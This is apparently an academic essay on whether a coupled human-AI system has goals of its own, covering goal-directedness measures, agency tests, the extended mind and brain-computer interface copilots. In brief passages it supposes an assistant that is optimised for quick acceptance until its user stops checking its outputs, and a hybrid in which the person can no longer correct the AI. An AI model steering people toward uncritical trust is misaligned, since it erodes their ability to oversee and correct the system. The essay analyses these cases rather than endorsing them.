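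Choosing the best $\beta$ each time also removes the effect of the utility function's arbitrary scale. If we fixed $\beta$ at 1, a mouse that always went to the cheese would seem more goal-directed when we wrote the utilities as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. The MEG score is the same in both cases because the best $\beta$ adjusts to the scale.

The earlier *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses causal experiments to identify agents. MacDermott and colleagues object that this method only classifies a system as an agent or not, and that the classification can change if the modeller adds variables of a special type to essentially the same model of a mouse. MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness and avoids the second problem, though its result depends on the choice of variables in another way.

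If we don't know what goal the system might have, we can choose some target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and search for the utility function over them that scores highest.

### The experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and gains 10 points in a goal square at the top right. The rest of the top row is a cliff, where the agent loses 10 points, and it loses 1 point in every other square. On each move, the wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent an extra square upwards. They scored each policy for the actual reward function, and then for the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

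In one experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, its goal-directedness score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal found. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. The scores fell as the agent got worse, as one would hope.

In the other experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four. There are many ways to do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best goal they found stayed between 32 and 36. Even with four goal squares, the agent kept heading for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewarded only those predicted its behavior better than the actual reward did.

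If the goal that predicts best is the one a system has, this agent's goal was to reach only the nearest squares, even though its policy was optimal for a reward that covered all four. The goal that best predicts a human-AI composite could also differ from the one its engineers gave it. However, the search for the best-predicting goal is imperfect. With one goal square, the goals it found scored 34.3 on average over several runs, while the actual reward scored 37.8.

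### MEG in the two-option case

We can score the composite by using the person's signal, the assistant's recommendation and the chosen option as the target variables. We assume that the hundred choices reflect the policy exactly, so the signal and the recommendation conflict 10% of the time, and in those cases the chosen option matches each of them half the time.

Under $u_H$, the person's option is always worth exactly one point more than the other. A noisy optimiser of $u_H$ must therefore choose it with the same probability every time, whether or not the assistant agrees. The output matches her signal 95% of the time, so the best choice for this probability is 0.95, and the score is

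$$\ln 2 + 0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.69 - 0.20 = 0.49.$$

A's score is the same, with the assistant's option in place of the person's.

Under J's utility function, $u_H + u_A$, the options are two points apart when the inputs agree and equal when they conflict. If we let $\beta$ grow without limit, the noisy optimiser always takes the agreed option and chooses at random in a conflict. This is exactly what the interface does. The score is

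$$\ln 2 + 0.9 \ln 1 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9 \ln 2 \approx 0.62.$$

No predictor that uses these variables could do better, because the missing 0.07 comes from a coin toss that nothing in them predicts.

| Interpretation | Probability of the agreed option | Probability of the person's option in a conflict | Gain over random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
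| J | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| T | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62, but not for a single utility function |

The difference between 0.49 and 0.62 is the gain per choice. Over a hundred choices it comes to about 12.9, so the outputs were about 400,000 ($e^{12.9}$) times less probable under H when we gave it a slip rate of 5%.

The compromise goal therefore predicts the composite's behaviour better than either component's goal does, if we treat mistakes as noisy optimisation. As before, a defender of H can reject that account and say that the composite makes mistakes only in conflicts.

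MEG also builds in the assumption J needed, that an indifferent agent picks each option half the time. That assumption does not follow from a goal alone. McGregor and colleagues prove that in their framework no goal makes a random policy the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies that the random policy mixes would do equally well.

T gives each output the same probability that J does, so it predicts equally well, but MEG scores one utility function at a time and T has two. We could score T's agents separately. If we add what the person wants to the model and treat her signal as the decision, signalling for the option she wants always raises her chance of getting it by half. She always signals for that option, so she scores 0.69, the maximum. The assistant scores 0.69 for its recommendations in the same way.

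T's 0.69 and J's 0.62 are scores for predicting different things, so the higher score doesn't show that T is better. J's score is 0.07 lower because of the coin toss, which T's agents don't predict either. One agent and two agents are still tied at predicting the interface's outputs.

J also ties with other single goals. Suppose an agent cares only about pleasing the person and the assistant at once, so that its utility is the product $u_H \times u_A$. It takes the agreed option when there is one and is indifferent in a conflict, so it also scores 0.62. The two agents would differ if the interface could also leave the screen blank, because J's agent would rather please only the person or only the assistant than neither, while the other agent would be indifferent.

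### Opposite goals, means and ends

Since $\beta$ can be negative, a goal and its opposite always get the same score. The composite gives the person what she wants 95% of the time, yet it scores 0.49 both for the goal of doing so and for the goal of thwarting her. MacDermott and colleagues explain in a footnote that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the system did so well, or so badly, by accident. They add that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, in which case the goal of thwarting her would score −0.49. This change is sensible, but it assumes that a system usually gets what it wants more often than it would by luck.

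MEG is also poor at distinguishing means from ends. Suppose a system's decision is connected with a final outcome only through an intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, with the best utility function for each outcome, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. This is because any utility function over the final outcomes can be converted into one over the intermediate outcomes, by giving each intermediate outcome the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so they lead to the same predictions.

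A manufacturer may want a user to accept an AI's outputs quickly only because quick acceptance keeps her subscribed. If the outputs affect her subscription only through how quickly she accepts them, the combined human-AI system scores at least as high for quick acceptance as for keeping her subscribed. We therefore can't tell from a high score for quick acceptance whether it is the goal or only a means to keeping her subscribed.

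### The choice of variables

The choice of target variables can change which goal scores highest, even when the interface's behavior stays the same. If we consider only utility functions over the signal and the output, H scores highest, at 0.49. If we replace the signal with the recommendation, A scores highest, also at 0.49. If we include all three variables, J scores highest, at 0.62.

The three results can still be ranked by accuracy, because they are all predictions of the same outputs. The one that uses both inputs is the most accurate, so anyone who judges interpretations by their predictions has a reason to prefer it.

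But adding variables is not always an improvement. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if we allow enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. Suppose the interface broke and always showed the left-hand option. With the signal, the recommendation and the output as target variables, it would score 0.69, because we could say that it wants to show the left-hand option, which is the "zav" goal again. Similarly, whatever the composite did, some utility function over those three variables would have predicted it as well as possible. With J, we could write the composite's goal down beforehand, using only the goals of the two components.

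MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by considering only the effects of the system's actions, not the actions themselves. For the composite, the target variables could be whether the person got what she wanted and whether the assistant's objective favoured the result. J still scores 0.62. The broken interface scores zero, provided that the person and the assistant each favour left and right equally often, both when they agree and when they conflict. J's score is therefore more informative, because an interface can fail this test.

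The score also depends on which situations come up. If conflicts made up 1% of the choices instead of 10%, J would score 0.69 and H 0.66. If there were no conflicts, H, A and J would all score 0.69. A composite whose components rarely disagree will therefore get almost the same score for either component's goals, whatever it would do in a conflict.

### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, think that MEG shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

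One of their objections, which Scheffler also makes, is that the same behaviour can fit both a goal and a more detailed description of it. MEG gives both descriptions the same score if they rank the mouse's options in the same way in every situation it meets, but the scores can differ if the rankings do. H and A differ in every conflict, so they are not just two descriptions that no choice has yet separated. The objection applies much better to J and the goal of pleasing both components at once, since no choice in the interface separates them.

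Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese in it. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so nobody could tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders. MEG is zero here, even if the mouse badly wants cheese. This is a problem if MEG is meant to measure the strength of the mouse's desire. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a grid without cheese provides none.

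Their other main objection concerns agents that respond to each other. MEG models a single agent and treats everything else as chance. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and each can see what the other does. If one walks away, it may be bluffing, or it may have a bad sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which it is. To predict either mouse, we have to consider what each expects the other to do. Game theory has methods for this, but they require us to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

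This is a serious problem for measuring real composites, because an assistant may adapt to its user while she learns to anticipate it. She might even signal for something she doesn't want to influence the assistant's next suggestion. It doesn't affect the scores above, because neither component reacts to the other in the two-option case. A quantity that is too hard to calculate may still have a definite value, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

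They also allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame. A frame specifies the system's boundary, which variables could show that it causes its own actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They do not compare particular frames, and they leave open how to choose one.

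A measurement can depend on a frame and still be informative. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, anyone who uses the signal, the recommendation and the output as target variables and accepts the noisy-optimiser model must conclude that J scores 0.62 and H scores 0.49.

But physicists can convert one speed into the other, and nobody has to decide which one is real. We can't convert "it wants what the person wants" into "it wants both equally", so an interpretivist needs a reason to prefer some frames. If a frame leaves out the recommendation, its worse predictions are a reason to prefer another. But J and T predict the outputs equally well, so prediction doesn't help us choose between them, even though they put the boundary of an agent in different places.

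### Measuring a group as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that earlier measures do not formally deal with groups. It counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, correctly predicts what the group does, even when someone intervenes on its members.

One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a common design for learning systems that has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately. Neither has maximising the reward itself as its objective. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with one decision, the two-agent model can still be correctly simplified to a model with a single agent that maximises the reward.

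They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on how much to pollute. After changing what the citizens wanted, they tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent, and compared the error with that of predicting no change. Treating each country as an agent reduced the error by 88.6% when countries adopted the median vote, and by 95.0% under a more elaborate voting rule. But it increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly selected citizen decided for the whole country.

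The coin toss in the two-option case resembles this last arrangement, with two voters instead of hundreds, but J's single agent still predicts the interface as well as any model could. Part of the explanation is probably that a country can choose any level of pollution, so a single agent with a combined goal would pick an intermediate level, while a random citizen may pick an extreme. The interface has no intermediate option. Jørgensen and colleagues could presumably accept both J and T as correct models of the interface, one more detailed than the other, which would leave the tie between them unresolved.

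### Willingness and capability

MEG gives a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how willing a system is to pursue a goal from how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance with its capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

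Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and it actually averages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness score is 1/2. If 16 cm were the best average it could achieve, it would score 1, even if another model could build taller towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and measurements were unreliable, but a model could measure a block any number of times. They first asked the model to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would build if it measured every block with the same accuracy and stacked the two that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved planning and building two towers of nearly equal height.

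They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

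The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. On a task that combined planning and building, no model did perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was better than both at building alone but no better on the combined task, so its score was lower.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be strongly directed toward finishing quickly.

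Beliefs also complicate measures of goal-directedness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids and used its internal activity to reconstruct its apparent beliefs about their layout. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if those beliefs had been correct, so many of them may have come from mistakes about the grid rather than failures to pursue the goal. The reconstruction is only a rough guide, since the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. In grids with a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

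The formula of Everitt and colleagues also applies to the composite. Random choices would give the person what she wants half the time. The interface does so 95% of the time, and could do so every time by following her signal. The score for $u_H$ is therefore $(0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.9. The score for $u_A$ is also 0.9, and the score for $u_H + u_A$ is 1, since no policy would earn more in total. The goal of thwarting the person scores −0.9, so this measure does distinguish a goal from its opposite.

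But a defender of H can dispute what the composite is capable of. If the coin toss is a limitation of the machinery, like a poor sense of smell in a mouse, then 95% is the best the composite can do, and H scores 1. A defender of A can make the same argument. To find out what a language model could do, the researchers tested it separately on part of the task. The equivalent here would be to switch off the assistant and see whether the output always followed the person, but that would no longer be a test of the composite.

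## One agent, two agents, or a person using a tool

Switching off the assistant spoils the test if the assistant is part of the agent, because removing it leaves a different agent. If the assistant is only a tool, the person is the agent, and she is the same agent without it. Goals belong to something, so an interpreter has to decide what the agent includes before ascribing goals to it. There are three main ways to do this for a coupled system.

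| Description | What has the goals | An output that follows the assistant in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The person and the assistant together | The agent's own choice, or its own mistake |
| Two agents | The person and the assistant, separately | A choice in which the assistant got its way |
| A person with a tool | The person alone | A fault in the tool |

H (the whole wants what the person wants), A (it wants what the assistant's objective favours) and J (it wants both) are versions of the first description, and T (two agents and a coin toss) is the second. The tool description makes the same predictions as the repaired H, which allows for slips in half of all conflicts, but it attributes the slips to the equipment rather than the agent. If H is right, we need to explain why one agent with a single goal so often acts against it. On the tool description, the agent is the person,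 who signals for what she wants in all 100 choices, and her equipment fails in five of them. One can also reverse the roles and treat the assistant as the agent and the person as part of its surroundings, as a customer is for a salesman.

These descriptions are partly compatible. A hospital may want to cut its costs while each of its doctors wants to cure patients, and both claims can be true because they are about different things. Likewise, the person in the two-option case wants one of the two options each time, wherever we draw the boundary. The descriptions differ on whether the person and the assistant together make up a further agent with goals of its own. If they don't, the composite itself has no goals.

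### Dennett's spare brain

*Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978) tells a story about a system with one body and two possible controllers. The narrator, also called Dennett, has agreed to recover a radioactive warhead from deep under Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick. Standing in front of the vat, he can't bring himself to think that he is inside it.

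The radio links fail underground and the narrator loses his body. When he wakes up in a new one, he goes back to the vat and turns off Yorick's transmitter. Doing this made him collapse the first time, but now nothing happens. The technicians explain that they have built Hubert, a computer duplicate of his brain. They had given Yorick and Hubert the same inputs for weeks and found that their outputs were identical. A master switch determines which of them controls the body, and it is set to Hubert. The narrator flips it back and forth and notices only a click. He can begin a sentence under the control of one and finish it under the other.

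In Dennett's "Where Am I?", the narrator takes away the switch between his two brains, its positions unmarked, and flips it once more at the end of his lecture. A different speaker takes over and thanks God. The two brains had begun to differ slightly two weeks earlier, and the difference grew quickly. Since then, this speaker has been trapped in a body that says and does things he did not intend.

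By this point there are two agents, who want to do different things with the same body. The second suggests a coin toss to decide who keeps it. It is harder to say how many agents there were before the brains diverged. There may have been one with a spare set of machinery, or two who always agreed, only one of whom was ever in control. Both descriptions predict every movement the body made. The narrator doesn't commit himself. He says that if someone connected the spare to another body, there would be two people then, "if not before".

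Comparing what each brain would have done in other circumstances might help us decide whether there were one or two agents. The narrator points out that identical outputs did not prove that the technicians had copied the brain's structure, so Yorick and Hubert may always have differed in how they would respond to some situation that had not yet come up. If they did, we have some reason to say there were two agents all along. But if they would have responded identically to everything until a random fault started the drift, their dispositions give us no reason to count two agents instead of one. Counting two pieces of hardware doesn't settle the matter, because the question is whether two pieces of hardware running in step make up one agent or two.

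Yorick and Hubert had the same goals until they diverged, so we know what those goals were whether we count one agent or two. A system can therefore have determinate goals even when the number of agents in it is indeterminate. In the two-option case, however, J's single agent has the goal of serving the person and the assistant equally, which neither of T's agents has. So if the number of agents is indeterminate, so is whether anything has J's goal.

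The story is also a problem for anyone who interprets a system only by its outputs. For two weeks the second agent wanted things that the body's behaviour did not show. An interpretivist can include those goals only by considering what the body would have done if someone had flipped the switch. For a composite, the corresponding evidence is what each component would do if it were in sole control.

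### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give a well-known argument for counting some tools as parts of a person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off. Inga wants to go too and simply remembers the address. She clearly believed the museum was there even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

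Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant, can get at its contents easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers are less sure about this last condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

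The assistant in the two-option case meets the first two conditions, because it contributes to every choice and is always available. It does worse on trust, because the interface has no step where the person accepts a recommendation, and if there were one, she would presumably reject the result in the five conflicts that go against her. She also didn't approve the recommendations in advance. So on these conditions the assistant is outside her mind, which favours the tool description or T.

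That answer could change without the assistant serving her any better. Suppose its objective is quick acceptance, and it gets better at getting it until she takes whatever it proposes without a second thought. It then meets the condition about trust, and so qualifies as part of her mind more easily than an assistant she keeps checking. The condition about past acceptance might exclude it, but that is the one Clark and Chalmers doubted.

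The conditions were also meant for beliefs. A notebook has no objective, so including it in Otto's mind adds to what he knows without changing his goals. If the assistant met the same conditions, we would have some reason to treat its information as the person's own. We would still need a separate argument to show whether its objective had become hers, had combined with hers as J requires, or had remained an outside influence.

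### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes an experimental test of agency. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

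In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three quarters of the time. A mouse that has learned this will choose left in order to slip right. It is an agent because its policy depends on where its choices lead.

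In a further experiment, the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, and changes in the ice stop affecting the mouse's policy. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The test can separate means from ends in cases where maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't. If an assistant aims at quick acceptance only to keep its user subscribed, it should stop pursuing quick acceptance once it learns that her subscription no longer depends on it.

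We can apply the test to the two-option case by supposing a fault makes the screen show the opposite of the interface's output. The person is told about the fault and starts signalling for the option she doesn't want, so by this test she is an agent. If the assistant keeps learning, it will reverse its recommendations too. The composite then works as well as before, and each component gets the option it favours 95 times in 100.

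But the assistant's program may be fixed, so that it keeps recommending the option its objective favours. In the 90 choices where the person and the assistant favour the same option, her reversed signal then conflicts with the recommendation, so the interface picks at random and she gets what she wants about 45 times. In the other 10, her signal and the recommendation agree, and the screen shows the option she wants. In total, she gets what she wants about 55 times, and the assistant's objective is met about 45 times. On this test a fixed assistant is not an agent, and the tool description fits better. It is unclear from the original description of the case which kind of assistant it involves.

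Even a fixed assistant may be part of an agent that includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. So the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts even though the finished policy generally doesn't. For a commercial assistant, the second agent in the composite could therefore be the assistant together with the company that trains it.

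If both components adapt, the composite passes the test as a whole, because its outputs reverse when the screen is reversed. Kenton and colleagues accept results of this kind. They model an actor-critic learning system as two agents at a fine level of detail and as one agent at a coarser level, and regard both models as accurate. A coarse model of the interface would contain one decision that affects two outcomes, what the person gets and what the assistant's objective favours. Kenton and colleagues take an agent's utility to be the sum of its separate utilities, so the single agent in this model would have J's goal. Swapping the screen does not favour either J or T over the other, but their full procedure changes every variable in the model, and some of those changes might favour one of them.

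Kenton and colleagues also describe a case in which the procedure fails. A person and a robot have the same utility, but only the person knows what she prefers, and the robot has to learn it from what she does. The procedure groups decisions by the utility they respond to, so it counts the two as one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and hope to fix it, perhaps with a condition about what each party remembers. But they know it is incorrect only because they set up the example with two agents. Nobody has that information about a real human-AI system, and an interpretivist might welcome the result that a perfectly devoted assistant and its user form a single agent.

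As with MEG, the procedure's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the outcome a decision is for, the procedure treats the nearest cause of that outcome as the goal. In a model that records how quickly the user accepts suggestions but not whether she stays subscribed, quick acceptance will look like an end in itself.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues think this dependence is unavoidable and that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, we may count a stick as part of the person holding it or not, depending on what the person is doing with it. Dennett's story mentions workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms and come to feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber, though they know they are outside it.

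Another of their examples fits the two-option case closely. A learning program may process its observations through a neural network and select actions with a random number generator. We can count all of this as the agent, or only the last few layers of the network. The interface also has a random element, the coin toss. If the coin is inside the agent, we get J, whose agent picks at random when it is indifferent. If the coin is outside, we get T, whose two agents act in a world that includes the coin, just as the mouse's world includes the ice.

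We have to choose more than where to draw the boundary. An agent also has to be the source of its actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. If our model includes the signal and the recommendation, the interface looks rather like the wall, since these inputs determine its output whenever they agree. If the model leaves them out, the output seems to start with the composite. An agent also has to adapt, and the interface does so if adapting means that its output changes with its input, but not if it means that its rule changes with experience.

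The criteria disagree about the two-option case. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the assistant is not part of the person's mind. *Discovering Agents* counts the assistant as a second agent if it learns and as a tool otherwise, and allows the person and assistant together to be one agent in a coarser model. On Abel and colleagues' view, each of these answers depends on a prior choice of frame.

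Abel and colleagues call that choice arbitrary, but their argument does not support a claim that strong. They show that a test for agency must start from a boundary, but some boundaries may still be better than others. A boundary that enclosed the person, the implant and half of the assistant's program would explain nothing. They also suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict and explain.

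This would exclude many frames, but perhaps not enough. We can treat the person and the AI as a unit to predict what will appear on the screen, but we have to treat the person separately to decide whether she agreed to a purchase. The narrator of *Where Am I?* faces a similar question when he imagines robbing a bank in California while his brain is in Texas. He would consider himself free if the court locked up only his brain, so a court that wants to punish him has to count his body as part of him. Different boundaries are useful for different purposes, so interpretivists who judge boundaries by their usefulness still need a reason to think that one purpose determines what the agent really is.

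### A classification of hybrids

We could ask how closely the person and the AI are coupled instead of looking for a single boundary. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-AI hybrids by the complexity of the AI, how much control the person keeps, and how richly and persistently the two exchange information.

In what Solé and colleagues call instrumental hybrids, the person makes the decisions and the AI carries out narrow tasks, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. In co-operative hybrids, both sides are capable agents but only loosely connected, as when someone works with a language model. The partnership lasts only as long as their goals and behaviour overlap enough. In integrated hybrids, perception, control and decisions are spread across the person and the AI. Solé and colleagues put future brain-computer interfaces in this class.

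These classes roughly match the tool, two-agent and one-agent descriptions. But the properties behind them come in degrees, and Solé and colleagues do not say how much exchange it takes to turn two agents into one. They also think a hybrid system's boundary can be ambiguous. Xenobots, small robots built from living cells, depend on the researchers who make them and the AI tools that help design them, and Solé and colleagues find it unclear where the organism ends.

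They further divide integrated hybrids into regulated and dysregulated ones. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor and restrain the whole. In a dysregulated one, the coupling is just as tight but the person has lost that ability, perhaps because of isolation or too much attachment to an AI that always encourages them, so mistakes and delusions grow instead of being corrected. The man with ALS who reads and corrects his sentences keeps a good deal of control. The person in the two-option case can't veto any single output, so her composite looks dysregulated, unless she can switch the assistant off when she dislikes the results.

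This distinction may matter more in practice than the number of agents, because it concerns whether the person can correct the system. We can often find that out without deciding what the system's goals are. But the distinction doesn't settle what goal a dysregulated hybrid has. H's defender will say that the system is failing to pursue its goal, and A's defender will say that it now has a different one.

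### How shared control mixes two commands

Engineers who build assistive devices have to decide how much the machine should contribute. In a simple form of shared control, the person and the machine each issue a command, such as a speed and direction for a cursor, and the device takes a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = (1-w)\times\text{person's command} + w\times\text{machine's command}.$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has direct control, at 1 the machine does, and at 1/2 the two commands count equally.

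Suppose the cursor moves to the right at 3 cm per second. Any of the following could have produced this movement.

| Person's command (cm per second) | Machine's command (cm per second) | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to the right | 8 to the left | 0 |
| 2 to the right | 4 to the right | 1/2 |
| 3 to the left | 5 to the right | 3/4 |

In the last row, the person is trying to go the other way. An observer who sees only the cursor's movement has one equation with three unknowns, so they cannot work out the weight or what the person was trying to do.

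Recording both commands helps, because we can then solve for the weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{output} - \text{person's command}}{\text{machine's command} - \text{person's command}}.$$

With the numbers in the middle row, this gives $(3-2)/(4-2)$, or 1/2. If the two commands are the same, the output equals the shared command whatever the weight is, and the formula divides zero by zero. This is why Dennett's narrator noticed nothing when he flipped the master switch, which in effect changed $w$ from 0 to 1. For the same reason, we can't use the 90 agreed choices in the two-option case to measure the assistant's influence. That interface can't average two options, so it selects the assistant's choice with probability $w$, which we can estimate only from the conflicts, where it is about 1/2.

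We couldn't determine who is in charge even from the true value of $w$. Imagine a machine that works out from the person's first movements which target she wants and then steers there almost unaided, with a weight of 0.9. It does most of the steering, but the person chooses the target. Another machine might have a weight of only 0.1 and always push slightly to the left. If the person's signal is weak, that push may determine which of two targets the cursor reaches.

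Averaging the person's and the machine's inputs can also produce behaviour that serves nobody. If the person steers towards a target on the left and the machine towards one on the right, equal weights may send the cursor straight between them. Neither was steering towards that point, though one could describe the pair as an agent pursuing a compromise.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes other devices that, instead of averaging, take over completely once they detect a particular mental state, such as imagining a movement. These devices complete tasks well, but users preferred more control. This complicates every interpretation that mentions what the person wants. If she wants to pick up the cup herself, a device that puts it in front of her gives her only part of what she wants.

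### Brain signals with an AI copilot

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Johannes Lee and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reports one of the clearest recent tests of shared control. It describes the wearable UCLA system that helped a participant move four blocks. According to UCLA, there were four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. A neural network converted the recordings into movements, and an AI copilot helped complete them.

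In the first task, participants had 24 seconds to move a cursor to a green target, which appeared at one of eight positions around a circle, and had to hold it there for half a second. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot multiplied the paralysed participant's performance by 3.9 and the other participants' by 2.1.

The second task used a robotic arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses. In the simpler version, participants had to move one block to one cross. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. In the longer version, participants had to move all four blocks in a prescribed order. The paralysed man could not do this without the copilot, but finished in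 about six and a half minutes with it.

Lee and colleagues' sample was only four people, chosen partly because their brain signals were usable. Two other people with paralysis took part for a day, but the system could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study included only one patient and that the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life.

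Fernández also explains that a copilot can help so much because once someone has decided to reach for a glass of water, the remaining movements are fairly predictable. The hard part is to identify the goal. The cursor copilot was a neural network with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning over 1.2 million steps. Fernández says it could use earlier movements and context as well as the current brain signal.

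Lee and colleagues had to ensure that the system did not simply detect where people were looking. Eye movements create electrical signals that the cap also picks up, and people tend to look at the target they want. The researchers therefore trained the decoder on a task in which the target's position gave no clue to the correct action. For example, the screen might show the words "Left Leg" at the upper right, and the cursor moved towards them if the decoder detected the left-leg action. A decoder that relied on eye movements would do badly at this task. When the researchers tried to recover the target's position from the decoder's internal activity, they did no better than chance, which was one in eight.

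The robotic arm used a camera and a vision program to detect anything matching the descriptions "small cube" and "cross". When the arm came within 2.54 cm of an available block or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 cm apart, so the participant still had to bring the arm close to the right one.

The copilot thus contained a simple interpretation of its user, that someone who brings the arm this close to a block wants that block. Its list of things a person could want was limited to the cubes and crosses it recognised, so it could not have helped a participant who wanted to leave a block on an empty patch of table. An observer who concluded from the arm's movements that the composite cared about crosses would partly be describing that list.

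The interpretation was sometimes wrong. In four of the paralysed man's seven longer trials, Lee and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which the arm also had to infer which block or cross he was heading for from the distance to each candidate and the direction of the decoded movement. Twice the arm reached a cross but failed to put down the block, and once it picked up the wrong block.

Lee and colleagues could call that block wrong because they had chosen the green target and the order of the blocks, and the participants had agreed to follow their instructions. This let the researchers count successes and gave them evidence of what each participant wanted that did not depend on what the arm did. But the person and the copilot were also meant to work towards the same goal in every trial, so a block that arrives at the right cross fits H, A, J and T, as well as the description of a person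 using a good tool.

The improvement in performance doesn't decide between these descriptions either, because a score 3.9 times as high doesn't measure $w$. Fernández says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That is plausible, since the participants still had to indicate where they wanted to go. To test it, though, researchers would need trials in which the participant wanted something the copilot did not expect. They could create such trials deliberately.

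At home, nobody prescribes the order of the blocks. If the arm picks up the red block when its user wanted the blue one, the movement looks the same as if he had wanted the red one. Someone could ask him afterwards which he wanted, but if he answers through software that also completes his sentences, a coupled human-AI system produces that answer too.

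## Whether new tests or a look inside would settle the goals

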